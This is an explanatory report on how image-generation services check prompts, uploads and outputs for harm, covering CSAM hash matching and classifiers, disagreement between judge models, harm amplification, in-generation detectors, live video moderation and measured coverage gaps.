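κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of images on which the person and the program agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. ImageGuard scored 0.66 on toxic content (sex, violence, hate and similar harms) and 0.61 on privacy. Plain CLIP, which the researchers call the most popular tool for judging the safety of generated images, scored 0.17 and 0.08. If chance would produce agreement on half the images, a kappa of 0.66 means ImageGuard and the human labels agree on 83% of them.

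OpenAI also uses its internal guard model, Safety Reasoner, for image generation. The company trained it by rewarding judgements that matched those of human experts applying a policy. OpenAI often launches a new product with a strict policy and adjusts it as it learns more about the actual risks, so an image blocked in the first week could pass a month later. The safety reasoning that allows this flexibility used as much as 16% of all the computation in some recent launches.

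### Four judges and the same 7.94 million images

Researchers also use output checks as judges to measure how often an image model produces something unsafe. The result depends heavily on the choice of judge. For *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich and colleagues ran four judges over the same 7.94 million AI-generated images, which they had collected as training data, and over 1.5 million real photographs from the web. One of the judges, LlamaGuard-3, comes from a line of models that Meta built to check conversations with chatbots.

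| Judge | AI-generated images called unsafe | Real photographs called unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard | 1.21% | 0.94% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 1.72% | 1.07% |
| Stable Diffusion safety checker | 2.43% | 1.18% |
| LlamaGuard-3 | 12.76% | 3.38% |

The tools differed in which AI-generated images they flagged as unsafe, as well as in how many. LlamaGuard-3 flagged more than ten times as many images as LlavaGuard, but only about a third of the roughly 96,000 that LlavaGuard flagged. These published overlaps suggest that LlamaGuard-3 isn't simply stricter, since a stricter tool should have flagged nearly all of those images too. ShieldGemma 2 flagged a little under half of the 96,000, and the Stable Diffusion checker flagged about 30%.

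Differences in policy explain some of this. LlavaGuard put 37.5% of the images it flagged in its category for weapons and drugs, and 27.9% under nudity. The Stable Diffusion checker has only sexual concepts, so it should not flag pictures of guns, and its overlap of about 30% is roughly what one would expect if it recognised only nudity. Policy explains less about LlamaGuard-3, whose rate falls by almost three quarters between the AI-generated images and the photographs. The two collections show different things, but the other judges' rates fall by only a fifth to a half, so LlamaGuard-3 may be reacting to something about the look of AI-generated pictures.

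This disagreement is easy to miss because nearly all the images are harmless. ShieldGemma 2 passed 98.8% of the images that LlavaGuard passed, but most of these must be pictures that any sensible judge would pass. The photographs show the same pattern. 6.1% of them were flagged by at least one judge, and the four judges' separate rates add up to 6.6%, so more than nine in ten of the flagged photographs were flagged by only one judge. None of the 1.5 million photographs had a score above 0.5 for sexual content in the collection's own scoring.

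Nobody labelled the 7.94 million images by hand, so these figures can't show which judge is most accurate. LlamaGuard-3 may be wrongly flagging a million safe images, or the others may be missing many unsafe ones, or both. Most of the researchers also helped to develop LlavaGuard, which they chose as their main judge, although they publish the results of all four.

Stating that "5% of this model's images are unsafe" therefore means little without specifying the judge, the policy and the kind of pictures. The main results of *No Safe Dose* need the same caution. The 16.6% figure for the model trained on no unsafe pictures came from LlavaGuard, but the figure ranged from 9.2% to 19.3% across the four judges.

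Comparisons made with a single judge are more reliable. All four judges gave the lowest rate to the model trained on filtered data and the highest to the model whose training data was 5% unsafe, with the model trained on the original data in between. So it is reasonable to believe a paper that finds one model safer than another when the same judge rated both, but much less reasonable to compare percentages from different papers.

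The disagreement between judges affects how a service should combine checks. Withholding every image that any of the four judges flagged would have removed about 16% of the AI-generated collection, mostly because of LlamaGuard-3. Withholding only images that at least two judges flagged would have removed no more than about 2.2%. The second rule would annoy far fewer users, but it would let through any harm that only one judge can recognise.

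### Hash matching for known abuse images

Hash matching is the nearest equivalent of a blocklist for pictures. Services use it to find CSAM that somebody has already identified. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the United States and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) in Britain maintain lists of hashes, or digital fingerprints, of such images. A service computes a picture's hash and looks for it in the list, so it can recognise known images without storing copies of them.

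An ordinary checksum of a file changes completely when a single pixel changes, so services use perceptual hashes instead. These describe the broad pattern of light and dark in a picture, and two copies of different sizes have nearly the same hash. PDQ, a method published by Meta, produces 256 bits per image. A program compares two hashes h and k by counting the positions in which they differ, and reports a match if

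d(h, k) ≤ t

where t is the number of differences the operator will tolerate. A higher t catches more altered copies but makes it likelier that two unrelated pictures will match.

OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for developers, recommends PDQ and NCMEC's lists, one of which covers AI-generated CSAM. It also recommends an IWF service that small companies can use with very little technical knowledge. IWF's *Teens face crisis of online sexual exploitation* says the charity offers free hash checking because many responsible platforms lack the resources to protect their sites.

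Hash matching is of limited use on the output of an image model, because each generated image is new. Newly created material by definition won't match any existing hash, as ROOST, an organisation that makes free software for safety teams, points out in *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). Matching is more useful for photographs that users upload, and OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* describes using it there, together with a classifier from the child-protection organisation Thorn. Developers can also use hash matching to clean training data, as the video company Runway does.

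### Classifiers and proxies for new abuse images

To find abuse images that nobody has listed, a service needs a classifier that estimates how likely a picture is to be CSAM. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* counts fewer than five on the market, and nearly all the companies that disclose which outside product they use name either Thorn's or Google's. Google's tool gives pictures that are more likely to be abusive a higher priority for human review.

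The best training data for such a classifier is material that investigators have confirmed as CSAM, which is a crime to possess in most countries. A developer without lawful access to it can instead combine two programs, one that detects nudity or sexual content and one that estimates age. The combined system flags a picture if the first program finds sexual content and the second estimates that a person in it is under 18. Developers can train and test each program separately on lawful pictures.

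A proxy works only when both halves are right. If the first recognises 90% of sexual images and the second recognises 80% of children, the combination can catch at most 80% of abuse images, and it catches 72% if their mistakes are independent. Age is also hard to judge from a picture, especially for teenagers and young adults. *T2ISafety* also trained ImageGuard to sort people into age groups, and the model's kappa with human labels was 0.44 for age, compared with 0.84 for gender. Nudity is a poor indicator of abuse, because a family's photograph of a toddler in the bath contains nudity and some abuse images show a clothed child.

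### OpenAI's classifier

In November 2026 OpenAI released a CSAM classifier trained and evaluated with NCMEC's help on access-controlled material from past cases. OpenAI offers it free to vetted organisations. The classifier's main signal indicates whether an image may be CSAM, and a separate signal indicates whether the material may be AI-generated. The model card, published the same day, also lists internal signals for severe subcategories (OpenAI, 2026).

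People review the images that the classifier flags. According to ROOST, OpenAI approves only organisations that can review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. A service can withhold an image immediately, but a trained reviewer should look at it before the service accuses anyone. Each false alarm takes up a reviewer's time, so precision matters more here than for a check that only blacks out an image.

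Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that, on images users had uploaded, the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. A flagged image would therefore be about twice as likely to contain abuse. For example, if the old tool flagged 1,000 images, of which 200 were abusive, the new one would flag 520 and still find about 200, raising the share of flagged images that were abusive from 20% to 38%.

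This means much less work for reviewers, but the comparison is with one earlier tool and doesn't measure how many abusive images both tools missed. It also covers uploads, which a service checks at the input. A classifier that works well on uploaded photographs might do better or worse on pictures straight from an image model, although the model card reports results for AI-generated material separately.

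Three companies tested the classifier before its release, and each reported a different quantity:

- fal, which hosts image and video models for developers, found that its reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new CSAM. This is a measure of precision, but only for the flags of which the classifier was most certain.
- invideo AI, a video-generation service, banned a user in one in four flagged cases. The remaining cases were not necessarily false alarms, because a ban also depends on the company's rules and on what its reviewers can establish.
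- SafetyKit, which sells moderation software, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. This is recall, and says nothing about how many harmless cartoons the classifier flagged.

ROOST notes that the model card explains why a classifier's precision on a prepared test set can differ greatly from its precision on real traffic. The cause is the base rate, the share of images that are abusive. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of abusive images and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. On a test set of 10,000 images, half of them abusive, it makes 4,500 correct flags and 50 false ones, for a precision of about 99%. In a million uploads, of which 100 are abusive, it makes 90 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones, for a precision below 1%.

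The most troubling result in the model card is that the classifier was worse at detecting CSAM images tagged as Black. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, report that the main signal caught about 61.3% of these images, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. It therefore missed nearly 39% of the images tagged as Black and 10% to 16% of the others. If the test set resembles reality, abuse of Black children is two and a half to four times as likely to escape the classifier as abuse of children in the other groups.

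The published figures don't establish the cause. Black children may be scarce in the training data, or their images may differ from the others in a way that makes detection harder. The tags are also estimates, and Rodriguez and colleagues object that American racial categories do not measure how people look. A service could catch more of the missed images by lowering the threshold, but it would have to lower it for every picture, which would send its reviewers many more harmless ones. ROOST adds that the classifier performs worse on images of the youngest children, and that OpenAI has not yet tested it on video.

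No other developer of a CSAM classifier has published such a card, so nobody outside these companies can tell whether the rival products are fairer. Rodriguez and colleagues expect similar gaps in them, because researchers have found racial disparities in both text moderation and image filtering for years. They bluntly criticize the disparity in OpenAI's classifier but praise the company for disclosing it, and they want OpenAI to investigate the causes and demonstrate improvement. One of them, Camille François, works at OpenAI's launch partner ROOST, which connected the classifier to its own review software.

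### What the law lets developers test

A developer can test a check for violence by collecting violent pictures and counting how many it flags, but collecting CSAM to test a check in the same way would be a crime. Friedrich and colleagues state that they could not legally train or evaluate on CSAM, so the unsafe rates in *No Safe Dose* don't show whether a model can produce it. In *Our Approach to Child Safety*, Runway promises thorough testing before each release, but only "to the extent legally permissible".

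The law restricts two kinds of test. Measuring a classifier's recall requires running it on confirmed abuse images, which OpenAI could do only through its partnership with NCMEC. Testing whether an image service would block a request for CSAM requires making the request, and if the safeguards failed, the tester would have created an illegal image. Companies can instead test related abilities separately, for example by checking that a service refuses sexual prompts about adults and recognises children in ordinary scenes. They then have to assume that a system that passes both tests will also block sexual prompts about children.

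In November 2025 the British government proposed allowing the second kind of test. Under its amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill, it could authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to test whether models can generate CSAM. They could then test a complete service, including its output audit, without risking prosecution. The amendment would help less with the first kind of test, because measuring recall still requires a large and varied set of confirmed CSAM images, and the bodies that hold such images have good reasons to restrict access.

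Even lawful access to abuse imagery doesn't make classifiers' results comparable. OpenAI used NCMEC's data, whereas other classifiers were trained on sources such as Britain's Child Abuse Imagery Database, and Rodriguez and colleagues think the classifiers' performance probably differs completely. In its model card, OpenAI calls for a shared, independent benchmark on which several classifiers could be tested with the same images and definitions. ROOST has started research, led by Rebecca Portnoff, into the accuracy of existing tools and plans to work on the question with OpenAI and others.

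## Can a check judge prompt and image together, or run during generation?

The checks described so far examine the prompt, an uploaded image or the finished picture separately. Each check can judge its own item correctly and still miss that the request as a whole is harmful.

An uploaded image and a prompt can be harmful together even if each is harmless alone. For example, a user might upload a photograph of a colleague at his desk and ask the service to add handcuffs and a police officer. The photograph is an ordinary portrait, and the same instruction could be used to make a poster for a crime drama. Together they produce a convincing picture of a recognisable man in an arrest that never happened. An output audit is unlikely to withhold the picture because it contains no nudity or violence.

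A check can detect this only if it connects the upload, the instruction and the result. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, the title of a 2026 study of how image-editing systems handle unsafe inputs, describes one way to fail, by checking the instruction and neglecting the picture. Even a check that covers all three can only pick out the requests in which consent matters, and can't establish whether the colleague gave it.

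In the second case, the user uploads nothing and asks for a portrait of a woman giving a lecture. The model draws her in a suggestive pose with her blouse half open. The input audit rightly allows the prompt. The output audit scores the picture 0.4 for sexual content, below its threshold of 0.5, and allows it too. The same picture might be acceptable if the user had asked for a lingerie advertisement.

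### Harm amplification

Hao, Shelby and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Amplification in Text-to-Image Models*, give this second problem a name and a definition. A model amplifies harm when the image i that it makes from a prompt t satisfies

H(i) > H(t) + τ

where H is a measure of harm and τ is the margin that the service tolerates. If the lecture prompt scores 0.05, the portrait scores 0.4 and τ is 0.2, the model has amplified harm. The researchers leave the choice of τ to each service. In one of their examples, Stable Diffusion 2.1 responded to a request for a person venting frustration with a picture spattered with blood.

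The definition requires comparable scores for text and images, which separate classifiers don't necessarily provide. The researchers propose three ways to make the comparison:

- **Typical scores.** This method sorts prompts into five bands by harm score. For each band, it finds the image score that 95% of the model's pictures stay below, and then fits a line through the five cut-offs. A picture above the line counts as amplified. The researchers set the cut-offs using four images for each of 497,157 prompts.
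- **Matching bands.** This method sorts prompts and images into the same five bands and reports amplification if the image is in a higher band than its prompt. It needs no extra data, but the text and image classifiers must use the same scale.
- **CLIP similarity.** This method needs no safety classifier. It measures how close the prompt and the image are to 15 words associated with the harm, and reports amplification if the image is closer by more than τ.

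The first method works despite mismatched scales, but it compares each picture only with others from the same model. If a model sexualises 10% of its pictures of harmless subjects such as lecturers, the 95% cut-off falls among those sexualised pictures, so about half of them count as normal.

To test the methods, five or six trained raters judged the prompt and the image separately in each of 1,125 pairs. A pair counted as amplified if a larger share of raters found the harm in the image than in the prompt.

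| Method | Sexual content: precision | Sexual content: recall | Violence: precision | Violence: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical scores | 86.4% | 98.5% | 46.0% | 83.1% |
| Matching bands | 91.0% | 95.0% | 70.8% | 55.4% |
| CLIP similarity | 58.5% | 92.0% | 32.2% | 56.6% |

The two methods that use safety classifiers work well for sexual content, but none of the three is reliable for violence. The CLIP results are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose its threshold to maximize the score on these same pairs. The pairs came from a public contest to find failures in DALL·E 2 and early versions of Stable Diffusion, so precision would probably be lower on everyday requests, where amplification is rarer.

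Those models are now old, but the five recent ones in the *InGuard* tests also produced some risky pictures from harmless prompts.

Amplification also affects some groups more than others. Hao and colleagues found that images of women were sexualised beyond the prompt significantly more often than images of men, with no significant difference for violence. They then varied a short prompt about a gay man, keeping the starting noise the same. Changing his race made little difference to how sexualised the picture was, but changing his sexual orientation made it considerably less sexualised.

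An output audit with a strict enough threshold would catch many amplified images without considering the prompt. Comparing the prompt with the image also helps show where the harm came from. If the prompt was harmless, the service can generate another image from different noise instead of treating the user as an offender.

### One model for the whole request

A vision-language model can check the instruction, any uploaded image and the generated image together. *ProGuard* (2025) describes a guard model for chatbots and image generators that receives a list of harm categories, the user's request and, if there is one, the response. It classifies the request and the response separately as safe or unsafe, and names a harm category if either is unsafe. If no listed category fits, it generates a new category name. A service could run such a model on the request before generation, then on both the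 request and the generated image.

*UniSAFE* (2026), a set of safety tests for models that handle both text and images, checks edits with a judge that receives the original picture, the edited picture, the instruction and a description of the intended result together. The judge describes what changed, decides whether the edited picture contains prohibited content, and rates the risk from 1 to 3.

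However, it is instructed to base the verdict "exclusively on what the Generated Image actually depicts". That is sensible for a benchmark, which measures what models produce, but it would be a poor rule for the picture of the colleague's arrest. A joint check needs access to all the parts and a policy about combinations, such as one restricting pictures that show a person from an uploaded photograph being arrested. OpenAI also uses a combined analysis for edits.

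The main drawback of a joint check is the time and computation it takes. Checking the result has to wait for the finished picture, so it saves no computation on generation, and it may require processing two images with a model of several billion parameters. In the closest published timing, *Moderation in Real Time* (McDowell, 2026) reports that the video company Runway's guard model reviews frames in less than half a second on average. The model has 25.2 billion parameters but uses only 3.8 billion at a time.

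A half-second check would add about a tenth to the time Stable Diffusion 3.5 takes to make a picture, and more than half to the time the fast version of *Lens* takes. Comparing two pictures could take longer than reviewing a frame. A service could limit the delay by running the joint check only when a user uploads a photograph of a person.

### Stopping a picture before it is finished

A check can also run while the image model is working. A diffusion model determines much of a picture's content in its first few steps, long before a person could recognise anything in the noise. Liu, Zhang and Long (2025) demonstrated this in *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems*. They gave Stable Diffusion a description of a bloody scene for the first step and a description of a dog on grass for all the others, and the finished picture still contained blood.

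The detector *Wukong* uses the layers of the image model that compute how strongly each region of the picture corresponds to each word in the prompt. In these layers, it replaces the prompt's words with words for seven kinds of harm, and a small trained network turns the result into a probability for each kind.

Other detectors use different signals:

- At every step, the model predicts which part of the current latent is noise, and this prediction depends on the prompt. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing It Before It Happens*, trained a five-layer network to classify the predicted noise.
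- Many models run twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without it, and use the difference to steer the picture. The detector by Li and colleagues summarises the differences inside the model at steps 5, 10 and 15.
- Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *FlowGuard*, replace the decoder with a much simpler formula that produces a rough picture of 128 by 128 pixels. They filter out some of the noise and pass the result to an image classifier.
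- *InGuard* estimates the finished latent from a half-finished one and classifies the estimate.

The estimate in *InGuard* takes one line of arithmetic. The models it covers are trained on straight paths from noise x₀ to a finished latent x₁, so that at time t, which runs from 0 to 1, the latent is xₜ = t·x₁ + (1 − t)·x₀. At each step the model predicts the direction of travel, v = x₁ − x₀. Combining the two equations gives

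x₁ = xₜ + (1 − t)·v

Suppose one number in the latent starts at −1 and should finish at 3. At the halfway point it is 1 and v is 4, so the estimate of its final value is 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3. In practice the model predicts v, so the estimate is only approximate.

| Detector | Decides after | Reported performance | Saved on a stopped run |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Seeing It Before It Happens* | Step 5 of 50 | 91% accuracy on plainly worded harmful prompts and ordinary captions | 90% of steps |
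| *Wukong* | Step 10 of 50 | 86–95% accuracy on three datasets | Over 80% of the time |
| Li and colleagues | Step 15 of 50 | 92–96% recall at a 5% false positive rate | 61–72% of the time |
| *FlowGuard* | Step 20 of 50 | 86–91% accuracy on image models used in training, 74–89% on others | 60% of steps |
| *InGuard* | 44–50% of the steps | F1 0.3 to 1.7 points below a check on the finished image | 50–56% of steps |

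The accuracy figures are not directly comparable, because the studies define a correct answer differently. *Seeing It Before It Happens* treats every prompt from I2P, a collection of prompts associated with unsafe images, as harmful. When Liu and colleagues generated ten pictures for each I2P prompt, 83% of the prompts produced at least one unsafe picture, but only 32% of the pictures were unsafe. A detector that stopped generation for every I2P prompt would be perfect by the first standard, but it would stop about two safe pictures for every unsafe one.

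The earliest detectors may therefore be relying more on the prompt than on the picture. *SafeRedir* (2026) reports that detection from the latent alone is close to random guessing in the early steps and becomes useful only later. Predicted noise can be informative at step 5 because the model computes it from the prompt as well as the latent. The predicted-noise detector's accuracy falls from 91% at step 5 to 81% at step 15, then recovers to 90% by step 50, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

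*Wukong* was tested against labels for the pictures themselves, which makes its results more informative. On I2P, which was not used in its training, it was 86% accurate, compared with 75% for the best text-only check. So the early steps contain useful information that the prompt's wording doesn't. The paper says *Wukong* is about as accurate as image filters, but its main comparison doesn't include any. *InGuard* does make that comparison and finds a small gap, although only for pornography, gore and five cartoon characters.

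A detector may also work less well on a new image model. *FlowGuard* uses the same classifier for every model and needs only a new simple decoder, which can be fitted with about 100 examples. But it caught only 66% of the unsafe pictures from SDXL, one of the models left out of its training. An ordinary image classifier was useless on the same half-formed pictures because it flagged all of them.

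In tests by Li and colleagues at a 5% false positive rate, the predicted-noise detector caught 76% to 91% of harmful prompts, depending on the image model, and *Wukong* caught 76% to 87%. Their own detector did better, but it has to be trained separately for each image model and each kind of harm. It also judges whether the prompt is risky, so it can flag a prompt that would have produced a harmless picture.

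Stopping a run early can save a lot of time. With Li and colleagues' detector, a stopped run of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium took 8.2 seconds instead of 21.2 on a consumer graphics card. But the check saves no time on harmless runs that pass it, and can add time to harmless runs that fail it.

Suppose a service receives 1,000 requests, 20 of them harmful, and uses a detector with 95% recall and a 5% false positive rate. The detector would stop 19 harmful runs and 49 harmless ones. If each stopped run saves 65% of the computation, the service saves the equivalent of about 44 full runs. But if the 49 users with harmless requests then try again and succeed, their retries add 49 full runs, more than the service saved. Where harmful requests are rare, a service might do better to let a flagged run finish and examine the picture more closely.

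### Live video

For some products, waiting for the finished result is not an option. Runway normally checks a user's inputs, generates the video, checks the result and only then shows it. It is now preparing models that stream video as they generate it, so the user would see the video before a final check could run. McDowell describes the system that Runway has designed and tested for this:

1. Runway checks the user's inputs, faster than it does for ordinary videos.
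2. While the video streams, the system sends frames to the guard model.
3. If the guard model finds prohibited content, the stream stops.
4. Runway checks the whole video before the user can download or share it.

The last check is still necessary because a frame that seems acceptable alone can be harmful in the context of the full video. This check can prevent the video from spreading, though not undo what the user has already seen.

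In Runway's tests, the input check blocked the most problematic content. Borderline inputs sometimes got through and produced glimpses of prohibited content, such as women's nipples, before the stream stopped. McDowell says these glimpses lasted less than half a second in one passage and less than a second in another. Both figures rely on an average review time, so some glimpses could last longer. A brief glimpse of nudity may be tolerable, but no exposure to CSAM is, so the service has to block it before the stream begins. Runway applies hash matching and a CSAM classifier to all user inputs.

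## Which harms do the checks catch, and which do they miss?

Automatic checks catch many explicit sexual images and much graphic violence. They catch far fewer hateful pictures, and they rarely catch stereotypes, realistic pictures that present false claims, or insults that only people from one culture would recognise. A service can fix some of these gaps in minutes by lowering a threshold that is too high. Other gaps exist because the check has no category for the harm or lacks the information needed to recognise it, and changing the threshold doesn't help with those.

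### Three image checks compared with human judgement

A direct way to measure coverage is to have people label a set of generated pictures and then run several checks on the same set. Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, did this with 1,500 pictures from five open image models. Five-sixths of the pictures came from news photograph captions that a language model had rewritten into prompts for sexual content, gore, self-harm, hate or harmful stereotypes, and the rest came from the original captions. They switched off the image models' own filters, so the test includes pictures that those filters might have removed.

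Eight people rated the pictures, with at least four rating each one. They judged each of the five harms separately as absent, mild, moderate or extreme, considering both how graphic the picture was and whether it seemed to promote the harm. The main analysis counts any rating of mild or above as harmful.

The researchers then ran OpenAI's moderation tool, Amazon's Rekognition and Google's ShieldGemma 2 on the pictures, with a threshold of 0.5 for all three. Each cell gives recall first and precision in brackets:

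| Harm | OpenAI's tool | Rekognition | ShieldGemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence and gore | 68.6% (93.4%) | 63.4% (93.7%) | 37.2% (59.3%) |
| Sexual content | 30.4% (98.2%) | 70.7% (64.7%) | 20.1% (10.0%) |
| Self-harm | 14.9% (93.3%) | 64.9% (17.5%) | 58.5% (9.4%) |
| Hate | 4.3% (3.5%) | 6.8% (100%) | 56.0% (22.4%) |
| Stereotypes | 8.2% (5.2%) | 0% (0%) | 31.7% (9.9%) |

OpenAI's tool and Rekognition each caught about two thirds of the violent pictures, and more than nine in ten of their flags were correct. On sexual content, OpenAI's tool caught only 30%, but its flags were almost always correct. Rekognition caught 71%, but about a third of its flags were false alarms. ShieldGemma 2 did no better than guessing on sexual content, which is surprising because the model has a category for it. The way the researchers ran the model may be partly responsible.

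Some of the missed pictures were borderline. When the researchers counted mild pictures as harmless, the recall of OpenAI's tool rose to 78% for violence and 44% for sexual content, so more than half of the clearly sexual pictures still passed. Precision would probably be lower in a real service, where harmful pictures are likely rarer. About a third of the test pictures contained violence and an eighth contained sexual content.

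### Gaps that a lower threshold would close

OpenAI's tool caught only 15% of the self-harm pictures, even though it scored a random self-harm picture higher than a random other picture 95% of the time (an AUC of 0.95).

The two figures are consistent if most self-harm pictures score below 0.5 but above nearly everything else. Suppose three self-harm pictures score 0.45, 0.30 and 0.20, and a thousand harmless pictures all score below 0.10. The ranking is perfect, but a threshold of 0.5 catches none of the three, while a threshold of 0.15 catches all of them with no false alarms.

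Real scores overlap more than this. Giakoumoglou and colleagues also calculated a measure that in effect averages precision over all levels of recall, and OpenAI's tool scored 0.66 for self-harm. A lower threshold would therefore catch many more of these pictures but also produce some false alarms. Most services would probably accept that trade-off, because at a threshold of 0.5 the percentages correspond to 80 misses out of 94 self-harm pictures and one false alarm.

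On sexual content, Rekognition has more than twice the recall of OpenAI's tool at a threshold of 0.5, but OpenAI's tool has the higher AUC, 0.92 against 0.83. With a lower threshold, OpenAI's tool could probably match Rekognition's recall with fewer false alarms. A service that compared the two only at 0.5 might therefore choose the wrong one.

All three tools had an AUC between 0.46 and 0.49 for stereotypes, so their scores separate stereotyped pictures from harmless ones no better than chance. Changing the threshold would not help, because a service that lowered it enough to catch half of the stereotyped pictures would also block about half of the harmless ones.

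### Hate and stereotypes

OpenAI's tool and ShieldGemma 2 have no category for hate or stereotypes in pictures, so the researchers used each tool's highest score in any category. The 4.3% recall for hate is the share of hateful pictures that OpenAI's tool flagged for some other reason, such as violence. The tool wasn't built to detect hate in pictures, but a service that relies on it still has this gap.

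Rekognition flagged very few pictures as hateful, and every flag was correct, as one would expect from a tool that recognises only a handful of well-known symbols. ShieldGemma 2 caught 56% of the hateful pictures, but nearly four in five of its flags were wrong. Its AUC was 0.64, so a different threshold would improve it only a little.

People also find hate and stereotypes harder to judge. The raters' agreement, measured with a version of kappa for more than two people, was 0.85 for both sexual content and violence and 0.80 for self-harm, but only 0.61 for hate and 0.62 for stereotypes. For example, the raters disagreed about a picture of a rally with British flags. The flag alone isn't hateful, so they had to decide whether the rest of the scene suggested hostility towards outsiders.

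Still, agreement of about 0.6 is far above chance, so people can recognise something in the pictures that the tools can't. All eight raters were Greek, and a more varied group might have agreed less.

A picture can also belong to several categories. In a larger set of pictures from self-harm prompts, OpenAI's tool flagged between 46% and 73% for violence, depending on the image model, but at most 13% for self-harm. The image models tended to depict self-harm as graphic violence. A service that blocks pictures flagged in any category can therefore catch many of these, but it can't use the violence flag to decide when to direct a user to a helpline, because the flag doesn't show that the subject is self-harm.

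### What the prompt gives away

The prompts in the same study were much easier to identify as harmful than the pictures. One text classifier gave average toxicity scores of 80% to the prompts for stereotypes and 81% to the prompts for hate, compared with 1% for the original news captions. An input check could presumably have stopped many requests whose pictures the three image tools missed.

However, the researchers had instructed the language model to write vulgar prompts, and nearly half of those for hate and stereotypes contained profanity. A polite request for the same caricature would probably get a lower score. The result shows that text classifiers recognise abusive language, which is common in hateful requests but not always present.

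*T2I-RiskyPrompt* allows a more direct comparison between prompt and image checks. Its 6,432 prompts cover six kinds of risk, drawn from the policies of seven companies and services and divided into 14 narrower categories. The researchers generated two pictures for each prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open model from 2022. Without a filter, 79% of the prompts produced at least one risky picture. The researchers then added filters one at a time and counted how many prompts still produced one.

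Dividing their figures with a filter by those without one gives the share of successful risky prompts that each filter stopped:

| Category | Text classifier | Sexual-image classifier | Q16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit pornography | 99% | 82% | 15% |
| Borderline pornography | 92% | 88% | 9% |
| Weapons and conflict | 87% | 4% | 57% |
| Bloody content | 61% | 1% | 73% |
| Terrifying content | 68% | 2% | 71% |
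| Drug crime | 96% | 2% | 67% |
| Theft and robbery | 88% | 6% | 64% |
| Illegal trade | 55% | 7% | 12% |
| Political figures | 66% | 0% | 17% |
| Cartoon characters | 29% | 0% | 4% |
| Company logos | 15% | 0% | 2% |

The two image filters cover different subjects. The sexual-image classifier is useful only for detecting pornography. Q16, a classifier trained on moral ratings of photographs, detects blood, weapons and frightening scenes but misses most pornography, as its developers reported earlier. A service that used only one of these filters would have a large gap in coverage, and its operators might not notice the gap if they tested only for the harms that filter covers.

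The text classifier stopped more prompts than either image filter in most categories. Telltale words in a prompt are easier to find than risk in a picture, which the researchers say can take many visual forms. In the drug crime and bloody content categories, a single keyword matches about 90% of the prompts. The image filter Q16 did slightly better than the text classifier on bloody and terrifying content, perhaps because blood looks much the same however the prompt is worded.

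Several features of the test favour the text classifier. The researchers had a language model rewrite the prompts to make their risky meaning clearer, though ordinary users are often vaguer. They then discarded prompts that didn't produce risky pictures. When a prompt produced two risky pictures, the image filters had to catch both. The comparison also includes no harmless requests, so a filter that blocked everything would get a perfect score. The figures show which subjects each filter covers, but not which filter a service should prefer.

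Copyright is the largest gap in the table. Neither image filter was designed to detect copyright infringement, and the text classifier was trained to recognise offensive language, which a request for a cartoon character rarely contains. The researchers' keyword list worked better, stopping almost all the prompts about logos and cartoon characters, because it contained the name of every brand and character in the collection.

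Image models show a similar imbalance. PixArt, one of eight open models the researchers tested without filters, produced risky pictures for 21% of prompts for explicit pornography and 91% of prompts for bloody content. The researchers concluded that developers put more effort into preventing pornography than into preventing other harms.

### Vision-language models and vague categories

Both image filters in that comparison are several years old, and vision-language models can cover more subjects. The researchers tested six such models on pictures that people had confirmed as risky. Given only general definitions of the categories, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL recognised 97% of the explicit pornography, 92% of the bloody pictures and 97% of those showing political figures, but only 2% of those showing illegal trade.

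A larger version of the model, with 32 billion parameters, hardly helped and recognised 5% of the illegal-trade pictures. But when the researchers told the small model exactly which visual elements to look for, it recognised 86% of the illegal-trade pictures, and its result for company logos rose from 64% to 95%.

The small model could find the objects in the picture but didn't connect them with the general definition of illegal trade. A service can't obtain these results just by copying the method, because people wrote the descriptions after examining pictures made from the same prompts. The test also contained only risky pictures, so it doesn't show how many harmless pictures the model would have flagged. But it suggests that a policy should name both each harm and its concrete visual signs.

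### False claims in ordinary-looking pictures

Suppose a user asks for a newspaper front page reporting that a real bank has closed all its branches. The picture would contain nothing violent, sexual or hateful, and it would be accurate if the bank had closed them. A check can recognise the harm only by establishing that the headline is false.

Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *False Claims, Credible Images*, tested how commercial image models and existing filters handle requests for images that present false claims. They collected 1,000 false statements about real people, places and organisations, on subjects such as elections, health, crime and the economy. They asked for images of each statement in ten formats, including a newspaper page, a television report, an official document and a phone alert.

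GPT-5.4 rated how clearly and convincingly each picture presented the claim on a scale from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success. The success rates were 77% for OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, 56% for Google's Nano Banana 2, 89% for xAI's Grok Imagen 2.0 and 73% for ByteDance's Seedream 5.0 Flash. Photographs of the supposed event had the lowest success rate of the ten formats for all four models.

The researchers tested three input checks and three output checks, along with a remedy of their own. The table gives the share of attempts that each defence intercepted. The top row, calculated from the success rates, gives the share that failed without any added defence:

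| Defence | GPT-Image-2 | Nano Banana 2 | Grok Imagen 2.0 | Seedream 5.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 44% | 11% | 27% |
| Input: keyword filter | 9% | 21% | 11% | 19% |
| Input: text classifier for unsafe content | 2% | 23% | 8% | 38% |
| Input: GPT-4o-mini | 12% | 25% | 8% | 26% |
| Output: Stable Diffusion safety checker | 8% | 31% | 11% | 28% |
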